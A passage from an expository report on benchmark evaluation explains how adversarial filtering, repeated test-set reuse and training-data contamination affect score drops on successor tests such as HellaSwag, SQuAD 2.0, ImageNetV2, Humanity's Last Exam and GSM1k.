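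For the last column, the calculation removes the guessed points from the MMLU score, lowers the log-odds by one unit, and adds the points that guessing among ten options would give. One unit is roughly the average loss of the five models. All five predictions fall within three points of the real scores, so the same increase in difficulty would produce about the drops seen for both GPT-4o (16 points) and Gemma-7B (29 points). The T5 models' scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE did not fit such a simple account. The close match between predicted and real scores does not rule out inflated MMLU scores, because the table would look the same if familiarity with MMLU had raised every model's log-odds by a similar amount.

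The extra difficulty has several sources. Wang, Ma and colleagues ran eight small models on 13,937 MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models answered correctly. Even if GPT-4o would have answered every removed question correctly, it would still score about 80% on the remaining MMLU questions, so this step can explain at most 8 of its 16 lost points. The researchers also added problems from science websites and two other datasets, and had GPT-4-Turbo write the additional wrong options. GPT-4-Turbo is also the model that falls furthest below its predicted score. It might be unusually prone to choosing wrong answers it wrote itself, but one model is too few to tell.

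### Choosing items by a model's mistakes

Adversarial filtering means building a test by keeping the items a chosen model gets wrong. Suppose the model solves half the items in a large candidate pool with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, so it averages 60%. The test builder runs the model once and keeps every item it fails. This leaves 10% of the easier half and 70% of the harder half, so one in eight of the kept items comes from the easier half.

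On the filtering run, the model scores 0 on the kept items, because the builder threw out everything it got right. On a fresh run it scores 37.5%:

(1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.3) = 0.375

The fall from 60% to 37.5% is real, because the kept items are harder for this model than the pool as a whole. The further fall to 0 is due to chance, since the builder kept some items that the model usually solves but happened to miss once.

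A second model could also average 60% on the pool, with the same two probabilities, but have a slightly different set of hard items. If four-fifths of the items fall in the same half, easier or harder, for both models, the second model scores 46.5% on the kept items. That is nine points above the filter model's fresh run, even though the two models are equally able on the pool. The gap arises because filtering picks out all of the filter model's weaknesses, including those that no other model has, while the second model loses points only for the weaknesses they share.

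This kind of selection also occurs when researchers divide an existing test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets aside the items that the three best models of the previous half-year all solved, and estimates abilities from the rest. At least one of the three failed each remaining item, so if the estimates reuse those answers, the three models will look weaker than they are. As an extreme case, suppose the three and a fourth model each solve any item with probability 0.9. On the remaining items, the three would average 63% and the fourth would average 90%.

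### Fairness to the filter model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models on four datasets, two that test entailment (MNLI and SNLI) and two that test common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They used each model in turn as the filter. They trained many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the examples, removed the test examples that the classifiers tended to get right, and repeated the process on the remainder. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

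Scores fell for nearly every model, and they fell further when the filter was stronger. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% on a task where guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Almost every model ranked several places lower when it had served as the filter, and none ranked higher.

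Phang and colleagues tested copies of the models that they had trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so bad luck on a single run can't explain those falls. The two sets of copies shared only their original pretraining, which means the disadvantage extends to other models built on the same base as the filter. A new version of a filter model may also be at a disadvantage, depending on how much it has in common with the old one.

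The unstable rankings are harder to interpret. On the filtered entailment sets, all models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places, and some reshuffling would happen even with a perfectly fair filter. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

Filtering also favoured doubtful items. Five people had labelled each entailment example, and their agreement was very high on the examples removed in the first round and lowest on those that survived a strong filter. An example with low agreement may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which.

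Instead of filtering existing questions, some benchmark builders have people write new ones until a chosen model fails. ANLI, an entailment test, was built this way in three rounds, with RoBERTa-Large as the target in the second and third. On those two rounds, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. BERT's below-chance results on HANS were evidence of a wrong rule because the test's makers had chosen the sentence templates without looking at BERT's answers, but RoBERTa-Large's low score on ANLI is partly a result of how the writers chose the questions. For reasons like this, Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of a filtered test with the model that did the filtering.

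Filtering with a panel of models spreads the disadvantage across more of them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that builders of recent benchmarks drop questions that at least a set number of models in a panel answer correctly. MMLU-Pro used a panel of eight small models, which included Gemma-7B but not Llama-3-8B, a model with almost the same MMLU score. From MMLU to MMLU-Pro, Gemma-7B's score fell 28.7 points and Llama-3-8B's fell 27.3. When both answered without step-by-step reasoning, the drops were 39.0 and 35.1 points. Gemma-7B's larger drops are consistent with a small penalty for models used as filters, but other differences between the two models could easily produce gaps of this size. A panel doesn't solve the problem of doubtful items, because all the filters in Phang and colleagues' study tended to select them.

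### From SWAG to HellaSwag

HellaSwag is a useful case because its builders used the leading model as the filter and also studied how that model had done so well on the previous test, SWAG. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built SWAG from video captions. One typical question describes a woman sitting down at a piano and asks which of four endings comes next. The right ending is normally the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

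The builders generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and filtered the endings rather than the questions. In each round, they trained a group of simple models on part of the data to recognise the real ending. In the rest of the data, they replaced wrong endings that the models easily rejected with ones that the models misclassified. The simple models used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice, and by the end they did little better than chance. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best models scored below 60%.

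BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) trained and tested it on versions of SWAG with information removed. Without the caption that sets the scene, BERT still scored 74.8%, where chance was 25%. With the words of each ending shuffled as well, it scored 60.4%. Since it could score this well without the scene or the word order, BERT was probably recognising stylistic traces of machine-written text that SWAG's filter had been too weak to remove. These results are much better evidence of a shortcut than a score drop would be, because they come from SWAG itself.

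For HellaSwag, the researchers used a better text generator, added passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and filtered with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT. People scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 questions, while BERT-Large scored 47.3%, about 39 points lower than on SWAG. The researchers had retrained BERT-Large on HellaSwag's training questions, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause the drop.

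BERT-Large still had the highest score of any model tested on HellaSwag, although it had been used to filter the items. ESIM+ELMo, an older system that was not used for filtering, fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag, so the items were not hard only for BERT. OpenAI's GPT scored 41.7%, but its result is harder to interpret because a version of GPT had written the wrong endings.

The size of BERT's drop depended heavily on the filter. In a side experiment, BERT-Large scored 63% on WikiHow questions filtered with the smaller BERT-Base. When BERT-Large itself was the filter, it scored about 41% on WikiHow questions that people had not yet checked. The text type and task were the same, so about 20 points came from the choice of filter. Part of this difference would come from BERT-Large's disadvantage on questions it had filtered itself, and part from a larger model's ability to find more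 of the recognisable endings.

Selection also raised the human score. People at first scored 60% on the video-caption questions. Their score rose to 94% after the builders replaced machine-written endings that people found realistic and kept the questions with the best agreement. The gap between people and BERT on these questions therefore comes partly from choosing questions that suit people. On the WikiHow questions, people scored 93.5% before any such checking, so the large gap there doesn't depend on it.

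The researchers also trained BERT-Large on one dataset and tested it on the other. When trained on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points less than when trained on HellaSwag. The filter could partly explain this gap. The reverse test avoids this problem because nobody had filtered SWAG against BERT. In that test, a BERT-Large trained on HellaSwag scored about 15 points less on SWAG than one trained on SWAG. Much of what BERT learned from each dataset was specific to that dataset, which is direct evidence of limited broad generalization. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues concluded that BERT had not shown robust common sense. Their experiments on SWAG and the transfer tests support this conclusion better than the 39-point drop does.

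### SQuAD 2.0

Builders can also make a test harder without using a model. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the Wikipedia paragraph it comes with, so a system can do well by picking the phrase that seems most related to the question, without checking that it is a correct answer. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The new question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A system scores on such questions only if it declines to answer.

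The best system, DocQA + ELMo, fell from 85.8 on the old test to 66.3 on the new one, even after being retrained on the new data. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Human scores fell from 91.2 to 89.5, but the first was based on one person's answers and the second on a majority vote among several people. The human drop may therefore have been larger than 1.7 points, though probably still far smaller than the system's 19.5.

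Rajpurkar and colleagues included a good control, which combined the same answerable questions with computer-generated unanswerable ones in about the same proportion as in SQuAD 2.0. One method paired questions with the wrong paragraph, and the other changed names and numbers and replaced other words with their opposites. After training on each type, DocQA + ELMo scored 83.0 and 89.6 on the development data, against 67.6 with human-written unanswerable questions. Having to decide whether to answer was evidently not enough to cause the large drop. The system had trouble with unanswerable questions that closely resembled answerable ones.

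The old score was still a fair measure of the task in SQuAD 1.1, which was to find an answer known to be in the passage. Results on SQuAD 2.0 showed that this skill did not extend to checking whether the passage contained an answer. In the formula from the first section, the drop counts toward the distribution gap, and it is weak evidence about whether systems had overfitted the old test items.

The two benchmarks also have different baselines. A system that never answers scores 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, where almost half of the test questions have no answer, but would score 0 on SQuAD 1.1. A score of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0 is only 17.4 points above that baseline, so the 19.5-point drop understates how poorly the system handled the new mix of questions.

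### Humanity's Last Exam

The most extreme selection is in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 public questions written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. The project aimed to replace tests like MMLU, on which leading models had passed 90%, and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Before submitting a question, the writer had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

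The builders logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers, who chose the final set. The first scores were very low:

| Model | Screened the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5 |
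| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4 |

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, so its drop is 86 points. Almost any question it could answer had been excluded, so a score near zero was inevitable, and Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining successes to randomness in the models' answers, which also lifted the filter model in the example above from 0 to 37.5%. The effect is much smaller here because at least three models had to fail each question, and for most questions more than three, which removes many questions that a model fails only by accident. GPT-4o's failures were therefore mostly repeatable, and bad luck in the screening explains little of its low score.

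The models that were not used in the screening are more informative. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, so the questions were very hard for at least one of these models too. o3-mini, which was also not used in the screening, scored highest, and o1 might have come closer if it had not been used to select the questions. But the subject scores suggest that this is not the main reason for the gap. On text questions, o3-mini led o1 by 18.6 to 7.4 in mathematics and 15.3 to 6.9 in physics, while o1 led in humanities, 8.8 to 5.2. That pattern fits a real strength of o3-mini in mathematics much better than a general penalty on o1.

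*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) applied the two-parameter formula to 29 models' answers. One version of GPT-4o had an unusually low estimated ability, about −1.8, with a wide margin of error. The paper attributes this to atypically low-scoring or inconsistent answers. GPT-4o's role in the screening could also be a cause, but the analysis did not test for it separately. Item difficulty is measured relative to the models in the sample. The median was 0.41, which looks surprisingly moderate for such a test, but it can't be compared with a difficulty from another benchmark unless the two share anchor items or models.

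### When selected items show a real weakness

A defender of these methods can object that if the items are valid, a model's failures on them are real, however the builders found the items. This is a good argument when two conditions hold. First, people find the items easy, which makes ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys unlikely causes of the failures. Second, models that played no part in the filtering also fail, which makes it unlikely that the test only captures the filter model's peculiarities.

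HellaSwag's WikiHow questions satisfy both conditions. People answered over 93% of them correctly even before the human checks, and ESIM+ELMo scored 31.5% on the final set, not far above chance. SQuAD 2.0 satisfies them too, since people kept most of their score and no model was used to select the questions. Both tests showed that the systems of the time lacked an ability ordinary readers had.

In Phang and colleagues' filtered entailment sets, models other than the filter also failed, but people disagreed about many of the labels. A failure on such an item may mean only that the model chose a defensible answer other than the official one. Phang and colleagues point out that contentious examples can still be useful if models have to predict the distribution of people's answers, which a single correct label hides.

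Humanity's Last Exam also fails the first condition, but for a different reason. Its questions typically need graduate-level expertise or very specific knowledge, so almost nobody could answer them across all the subjects. Low scores there show that models lacked much specialist knowledge and reasoning skill, not that they failed at something basic. A model with a low score could still have strong general capability by most people's standards.

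Even when a weakness is real, a filtered test is a poor measure of how common it is. In the worked example, the filter model fails 62.5% of the kept items on a fresh run but only 40% of the pool. To estimate the pool figure, a researcher needs a random sample of all the candidate items, including those the builder discarded. The screening log of Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough idea of how much selection mattered for that benchmark. More than four-fifths of the 70,000 attempts did not produce a question that passed, even though the writers were experts trying to defeat the models for prizes. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and one model's success was often enough for a rejection, so GPT-4o's success rate can't be calculated from the log. But on the questions that experts first tried, its success rate could have been far above 2.7%.

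## Repeated use of the same test set

Researchers usually report a model's score on a test that they and their competitors have already used many times. When they keep a model because it did well on that test, they select partly for luck, an effect called adaptive overfitting. A model that benefited from it will score lower on any new test, even one that is no harder.

### How luck gets into the best score

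Suppose a laboratory has 100 versions of a model, and each would answer 80% of an endless supply of items correctly. On a test with 1,000 items, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will score about 83.2% on average. If the laboratory publishes that version, it will score about 80% on a fresh test of the same kind, a drop of 3.2 points even though the items are no harder and the model has not changed. With 10,000 items, the expected drop would be only 1 point.

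The laboratory here chose only once, but choosing repeatedly can inflate a test score more, because small lucky gains add up. Suppose 200 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes/no questions. The best one scores about 54%. About half the programs score above 50%, by a little over one point on average. If researchers keep that half and take a majority vote on each question, the combination scores about 60% on the test but still 50% on new questions.

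*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the approximate size of the largest error in models' test scores for two cases. If k models are chosen without looking at a test of n items, the error is of the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier results, it can reach the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 50,000 items, these come to about 1 point and 14 points. Theory therefore allows anything from a negligible effect to one that would explain most of the score drops so far.

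### New tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues measured the effect on two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. One of them, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, with images taken from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. The mix of keywords affects which images a class contains. For airplanes, the most common keyword is "stealth bomber". Recht and colleagues therefore traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew new images from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in nearly the original proportions. One researcher selected images, as the original student labellers had done, and a second reviewed them. They also removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier until the new set of 2,000 images, CIFAR-10.1, was complete, so the models' mistakes could not influence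 the selection.

To build ImageNetV2, a new version of ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr for images from about the same period as the originals. Crowdworkers saw grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class, with at least ten workers judging each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the original images.

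Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives examples ranging from the best models to the oldest methods.

| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
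| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

The ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, PNASNet slipped from first place to third, while AlexNet and Fisher vectors stayed 64th and 65th. A straight line predicts the new scores well on both benchmarks:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 · old − 72.7

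ImageNet: new = 1.11 · old − 20.2

The ImageNet line predicts a score of 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8% for PNASNet, which actually scored 72.2%. So PNASNet's drop was normal for a model with its old score.

### What the slopes show

The line relating new scores to old ones had a slope above 1 for both datasets, with 95% intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A one-point lead on the old ImageNet test became a lead of 1.11 points on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the newest models' scores most, those models would have lost part of their lead on new images, and the line would have had a slope below 1 or flattened at the top. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drops.

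A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because harder images alone can produce one near the ceiling. In the first section's model of skill and difficulty, making the average image half a unit harder lowers a score of 90% to about 78% and a score of 98% to about 94%. The stronger system's lead grows from 8 points to 16, which is a slope of 2, only because few images were near the limit of its ability. Mild overfitting among the best models could therefore lower the slope from 2 to, say, 1.7, and nobody would notice it from the slope alone.

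A better check is to convert the accuracies into that model's units with the inverse cumulative normal distribution and see whether the newer systems lost more. On CIFAR-10, the seven systems whose scores appear in Recht and colleagues' main text lost between 0.42 and 0.47 units, and the best and the worst both lost 0.45, so a uniform increase in difficulty accounts for almost the entire pattern.

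On ImageNet, models lose 0.31 to 0.36 units, and newer models tend to lose more. If PNASNet had lost only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored about 73.7% on the new images, 1.5 points more than it did. Extra tuning since AlexNet could explain those 1.5 points, but so could a slightly wider spread of difficulty among the new images. Either way, most of the 10.7-point drop needs another explanation.

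Recht and colleagues caution that tuning might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which neither the slope nor the ranking would reveal. They say that testing for this probably requires new data from exactly the same source.

One of their experiments comes close to such a test for CIFAR-10. They retrained three models on a mixture of the old test images and most of the old training images, then tested them on the remaining training images. Over five splits, a VGG model scored 93.5% to 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the original test and 84.9% on the new one. The other two models also did about as well on the held-out images as on the original test. Researchers had mostly not chosen these models by their results on the held-out images, so if reusing the test set had inflated scores by a constant eight points, scores on the held-out images should have been lower.

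The researchers also ruled out several simpler explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test images have near-copies elsewhere in CIFAR-10, but these explain at most one point of the drop. Retuning a VGG model for the new images raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data also made little difference.

### Why the new images were harder

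The strongest evidence for a difference in difficulty comes from two other ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues built from the same pool of candidates. They varied only the rule for choosing images:

| Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
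| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

On the easiest new images, the models scored slightly higher than on the original test. A model that had only been fitted to the old test images would not recover its score on new ones, unless they happened to be easy enough to offset the inflation in its old score. The choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the full range of scores among neural networks after AlexNet.

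The original images in the table had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set, at 0.73, should have been about equally hard, but it was harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this discrepancy to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per image, a confusing image sometimes gets a high selection frequency by luck.

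Suppose that 90% of the candidate images are mediocre and 60% of all workers would pick each of them, while the other 10% are clear and 90% of workers would pick each of them. A researcher keeps the images that exactly nine of ten workers picked. Nearly half of the kept images are mediocre ones that reached that rating by chance, because the pool contains so many of them. ImageNet's original builders had already removed most mediocre images from their set, so an image there with the same rating is more likely to be clear. Matching the ratings therefore produces a new set with harder images. The same kind of luck inflates the score of the best of 100 models.

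Engstrom and colleagues checked this by having 40 workers judge each image again. The new set, which had previously had a slightly higher average selection frequency, now averaged 80.7%, compared with 85.2% for the original images. The frequencies rose overall, probably because the second study screened its workers. The original data also fit the explanation, because the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten.

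After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. That remainder also limits how much constant overfitting to ImageNet was possible, unless the new images were easier in some other way that hid it. But the correction weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so it no longer shows that leads grow on new images, though there is still no clear sign of the shrinking leads that overfitting would cause.

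People's accuracy fell much less than models' did on the new images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, reviewed about 40,000 old and new images and recorded every correct label. About 18% of the original images had more than one. A photo of a desk may also show a keyboard and a screen, but standard scoring accepts only one answer. Five trained people then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. Four of them lost 0.7 to 0.9 points on the new images, and the fifth gained 0.5. By the same scoring, every model lost between 5 and 8 points. Even a model trained on a billion Instagram images lost 5.9.

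A ceiling effect does not explain why the people's scores were stable. One of them scored 91.9% on the old images, below the Instagram model's 95.5%, and still lost only 0.8 points on the new ones. All five had co-written the study, and three had reviewed the images more than six months earlier. But the two who had never seen the images got nearly the same result, so memory is an unlikely explanation. In a smaller experiment by Recht and colleagues, nine graduate students labeled the hardest CIFAR-10 images from each set and averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

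These results seem to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers picked the new images less often. The likely explanation is that the new images are slightly less clear or typical. A crowdworker looking through a grid of 48 images could pass over such an image, while a trained person who spends a median of 26 seconds on each image and has 100 reference pictures for each class could still label it correctly. If so, the models were sensitive to small changes in the images that hardly affect careful people. This weakness contributes to the distribution gap, and the models would have had it even if nobody had reused the test set.

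(Later models overtook the best of the five people on the old ImageNet images, though not on those of objects, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). That comparison did not include the new images.)

The scoring rule may also explain part of the drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 models on both sets and found drops of 6 to 14 points, which narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct. It attributes the drop largely to single-label scoring. Shankar and colleagues' results suggest a smaller role, since the models they tested still lost 5 to 8 points when any correct label was accepted. The effects of scoring and selection frequency probably overlap, because a worker may skip an image whose main object belongs to another class, so it would be wrong to add them.

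A replication is also likely to miss overfitting to quirks of the original labelling process. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models with newly collected labels and found that recent gains on the original labels carried over less well than early ones. Some of the apparent progress came from learning those quirks. The ImageNetV2 team copied the original labelling process as closely as they could, so a model that had learned its quirks could benefit from them on the new images too.

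### Kaggle competitions

ImageNetV2 leaves some doubt because its images did not come from exactly the same source as the original ones. Kaggle competitions usually avoid this problem because the organisers split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors can tune their entries to their public scores throughout the competition, but they see their private scores only at the end. The average difference between the two scores is therefore a fairly direct measure of the adaptivity gap.

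Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, analysed 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, most average gaps lay between −2 and +2 points and were centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a small test set (one public test set had only 90 items) or a non-random split.

The best entries showed slightly more overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of the top 10% of entries were about one point too high. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the gaps were hardest to explain by chance among the top entries and easiest among each team's first entries, as mild overfitting would produce. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test items is a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

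Researchers may overfit to a reused test set more than Kaggle competitors do. Competitors know that the private score decides who wins, so they have good reason not to trust a lucky public score. A researcher who wants to publish a record on a public benchmark has less reason to be careful.

### New questions for SQuAD

SQuAD 1.1, a reading test in which the accompanying passage answers every question, is a closer parallel to ordinary benchmark research. Researchers had competed on it for almost four years when Miller, Krauth and colleagues made a new test by nearly the same procedure (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020). They sampled Wikipedia articles from the original list, used versions from around the time of SQuAD's release, and had crowdworkers write 7,938 questions. They ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard on the new test without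 changing the models' settings. Scores on the two tests differed by only 1.5 points on average.

The slope was 0.92, and overfitting would predict a slope below 1. XLNet's lead over an older model, AllenNLP's BiDAF, shrank from 17.9 points on the old questions to 15.8 on the new ones. Overfitting probably explains little of this change, because people also scored lower on the new questions, falling 2.7 points from 95.1 to 92.4, and XLNet's scores were almost identical to theirs. People can't have overfitted to SQuAD's test set through years of leaderboard competition, so the new questions or their answer keys were probably slightly harder for anyone scoring near the top.

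The study also includes a check on whether such comparisons can detect overfitting. SQuAD has a separate development set with public answers, which researchers used heavily to choose their models. Scores on this set and on the hidden test agreed closely for all but three models, whose developers had trained them directly on the development set.

A change in the source of the passages had a much larger effect. Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to write questions about three other kinds of text:

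| Source of the passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The models had good narrow generalization to new Wikipedia questions and much weaker broad generalization to other kinds of text. Years of tuning to SQuAD's test did not cause the 17-point drop on Amazon reviews, though a researcher who hadn't seen the results on new Wikipedia questions might have thought so. In both cases, models that scored higher on SQuAD still tended to score higher on the new text.

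Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, retrained 20 question-answering methods on each of 32 benchmarks. SQuAD's ranking of the methods agreed well with the rankings on five other benchmarks of human-written questions, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. So researchers had not simply found tricks that work only on SQuAD. Because each method was retrained for each benchmark, these results do not show that a model already trained on SQuAD would do well on the other tests.

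### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania and colleagues offer similarity between models as one explanation for why the damage was so much smaller than the worst case. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on about 85% of images. Given the models' accuracies, that figure would have been only 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

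When models are this similar, a test that happens to contain many items that suit them raises all their scores together, so choosing the best one adds little to the score through luck. In the example of 100 equal models and 1,000 items, any two models differ on 32% of the items if their mistakes are independent. If they differed on only 13%, about the same proportional reduction as among the ImageNet models, the winner's expected gain from luck would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.

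ImageNet's standard test set, with 50,000 images, gave more protection than this. Without using the similarity between models, Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test about 257,000 models and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of its true value. Taking similarity into account raised the number of models roughly fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers choose the models without looking at earlier results, so they don't guarantee the same accuracy on a real leaderboard.

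Researchers' habits may also help. Mania and colleagues cite an argument by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that researchers learn little about a test if they only check whether a new model beats the previous best and ignore the failures. The voting trick in the earlier example relied on keeping a hundred mediocre random guessers, which researchers would normally have ignored. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over another.

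### Language models trained on web text

Most of the models in these studies were classifiers that learned from a fixed training set separate from the test set. The closest to today's language models are BERT and XLNet in the SQuAD study. They learned from large amounts of general text, but their developers then fine-tuned them on SQuAD's training questions. Developers of current language models typically run one general model on many benchmarks, so the results apply only partly to those models.

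Picking the best score on a reused test still inflates that score through luck, and the effect is much larger on small tests. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so choosing the best of 100 equal models with 80% accuracy would add less than one point, even if their mistakes were independent. A drop of 16 points or more on a successor such as MMLU-Pro is therefore far too large to be explained by this kind of luck. Tests for coding agents can be much smaller. On a test with 89 tasks, the best of ten equal versions of an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score about 86% or 87%, so a drop of six points on a new set of tasks would not be surprising.

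Similarity between models is a less certain protection against overfitting for language models. Recht and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training classifiers, with similar algorithms on one fixed training set, may have left researchers with few really different models to choose from. Language-model developers can also change the training data, which gives them more ways to fit a benchmark. Researchers have to measure separately how similar language models are and how much that similarity limits overfitting.

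Training on web text also risks contamination, which these studies largely avoided. Contamination can inflate a score much more than selection does, and the reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet are no evidence against it.

Recht and colleagues propose that benchmark builders collect one large set of items at the start, divide it at random, and keep part hidden for several years. Because both parts come from the same source, comparing a model's scores on them would then show how much the public score had become inflated. The same method would work for language models, provided the hidden items never reach the web or the developers' training data.

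## Test items and test-like tasks in training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. They may also add material that resembles a benchmark, or train a model more broadly in the skill it measures. Each of these can raise the score on the old test, but their effects on a new test differ.

### What each kind of training predicts

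Contamination with test items is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share q of the items and can solve a share p of such items without memory. Then:

score on the old test = q + (1 − q)p

score on a fresh test of the same kind = p

drop = q(1 − p)

A model that can solve 60% of the items and has memorised 30% scores 72% on the old test and loses 12 points on a fresh one. With the same 30% memorised, a model that can solve 95% loses only 1.5 points. Contamination is therefore hard to detect in a strong model on an easy test, and a small drop doesn't show that the training data were clean.

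Training targeted at a benchmark also helps on new items in the same style, so a fresh test that closely matches the old one will show little or no drop. The drop is larger if the training material copied details of the old test, such as typical phrasings, that the new test lacks. Broad training in a skill, for example on many kinds of mathematics, should help about equally on the old test and a fresh one.

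A harder successor lowers scores whatever the models trained on. Suppose it lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by one unit. An uncontaminated model that scored 72% on the old test falls to about 49%. The contaminated model in the example also scored 72%, but it would have scored 60% without contamination, so it falls to about 36%. It loses 13 points more than the uncontaminated model, but nobody could tell that from its two scores alone.

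| In the training data | Fresh test, equally hard | Harder successor |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Drop, unless the model could solve the items anyway | Larger drop than for clean models with the same old score |
| Material made to resemble the test | Little or no drop if the new items closely match the old ones | Larger drop if the successor changes the style or format |
| Broad training in the skill | No drop | Only the drop that the harder items cause |

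The rows overlap in practice. A test question with new names and numbers is nearly the same as the original, and training on a wide enough variety of test-like material amounts to broad training.

### GSM1k, a matched test

GSM8K is a collection of school-level mathematics word problems, 1,319 of them in its test set. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of about 1,000 problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers checked that the two sets were similar in how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

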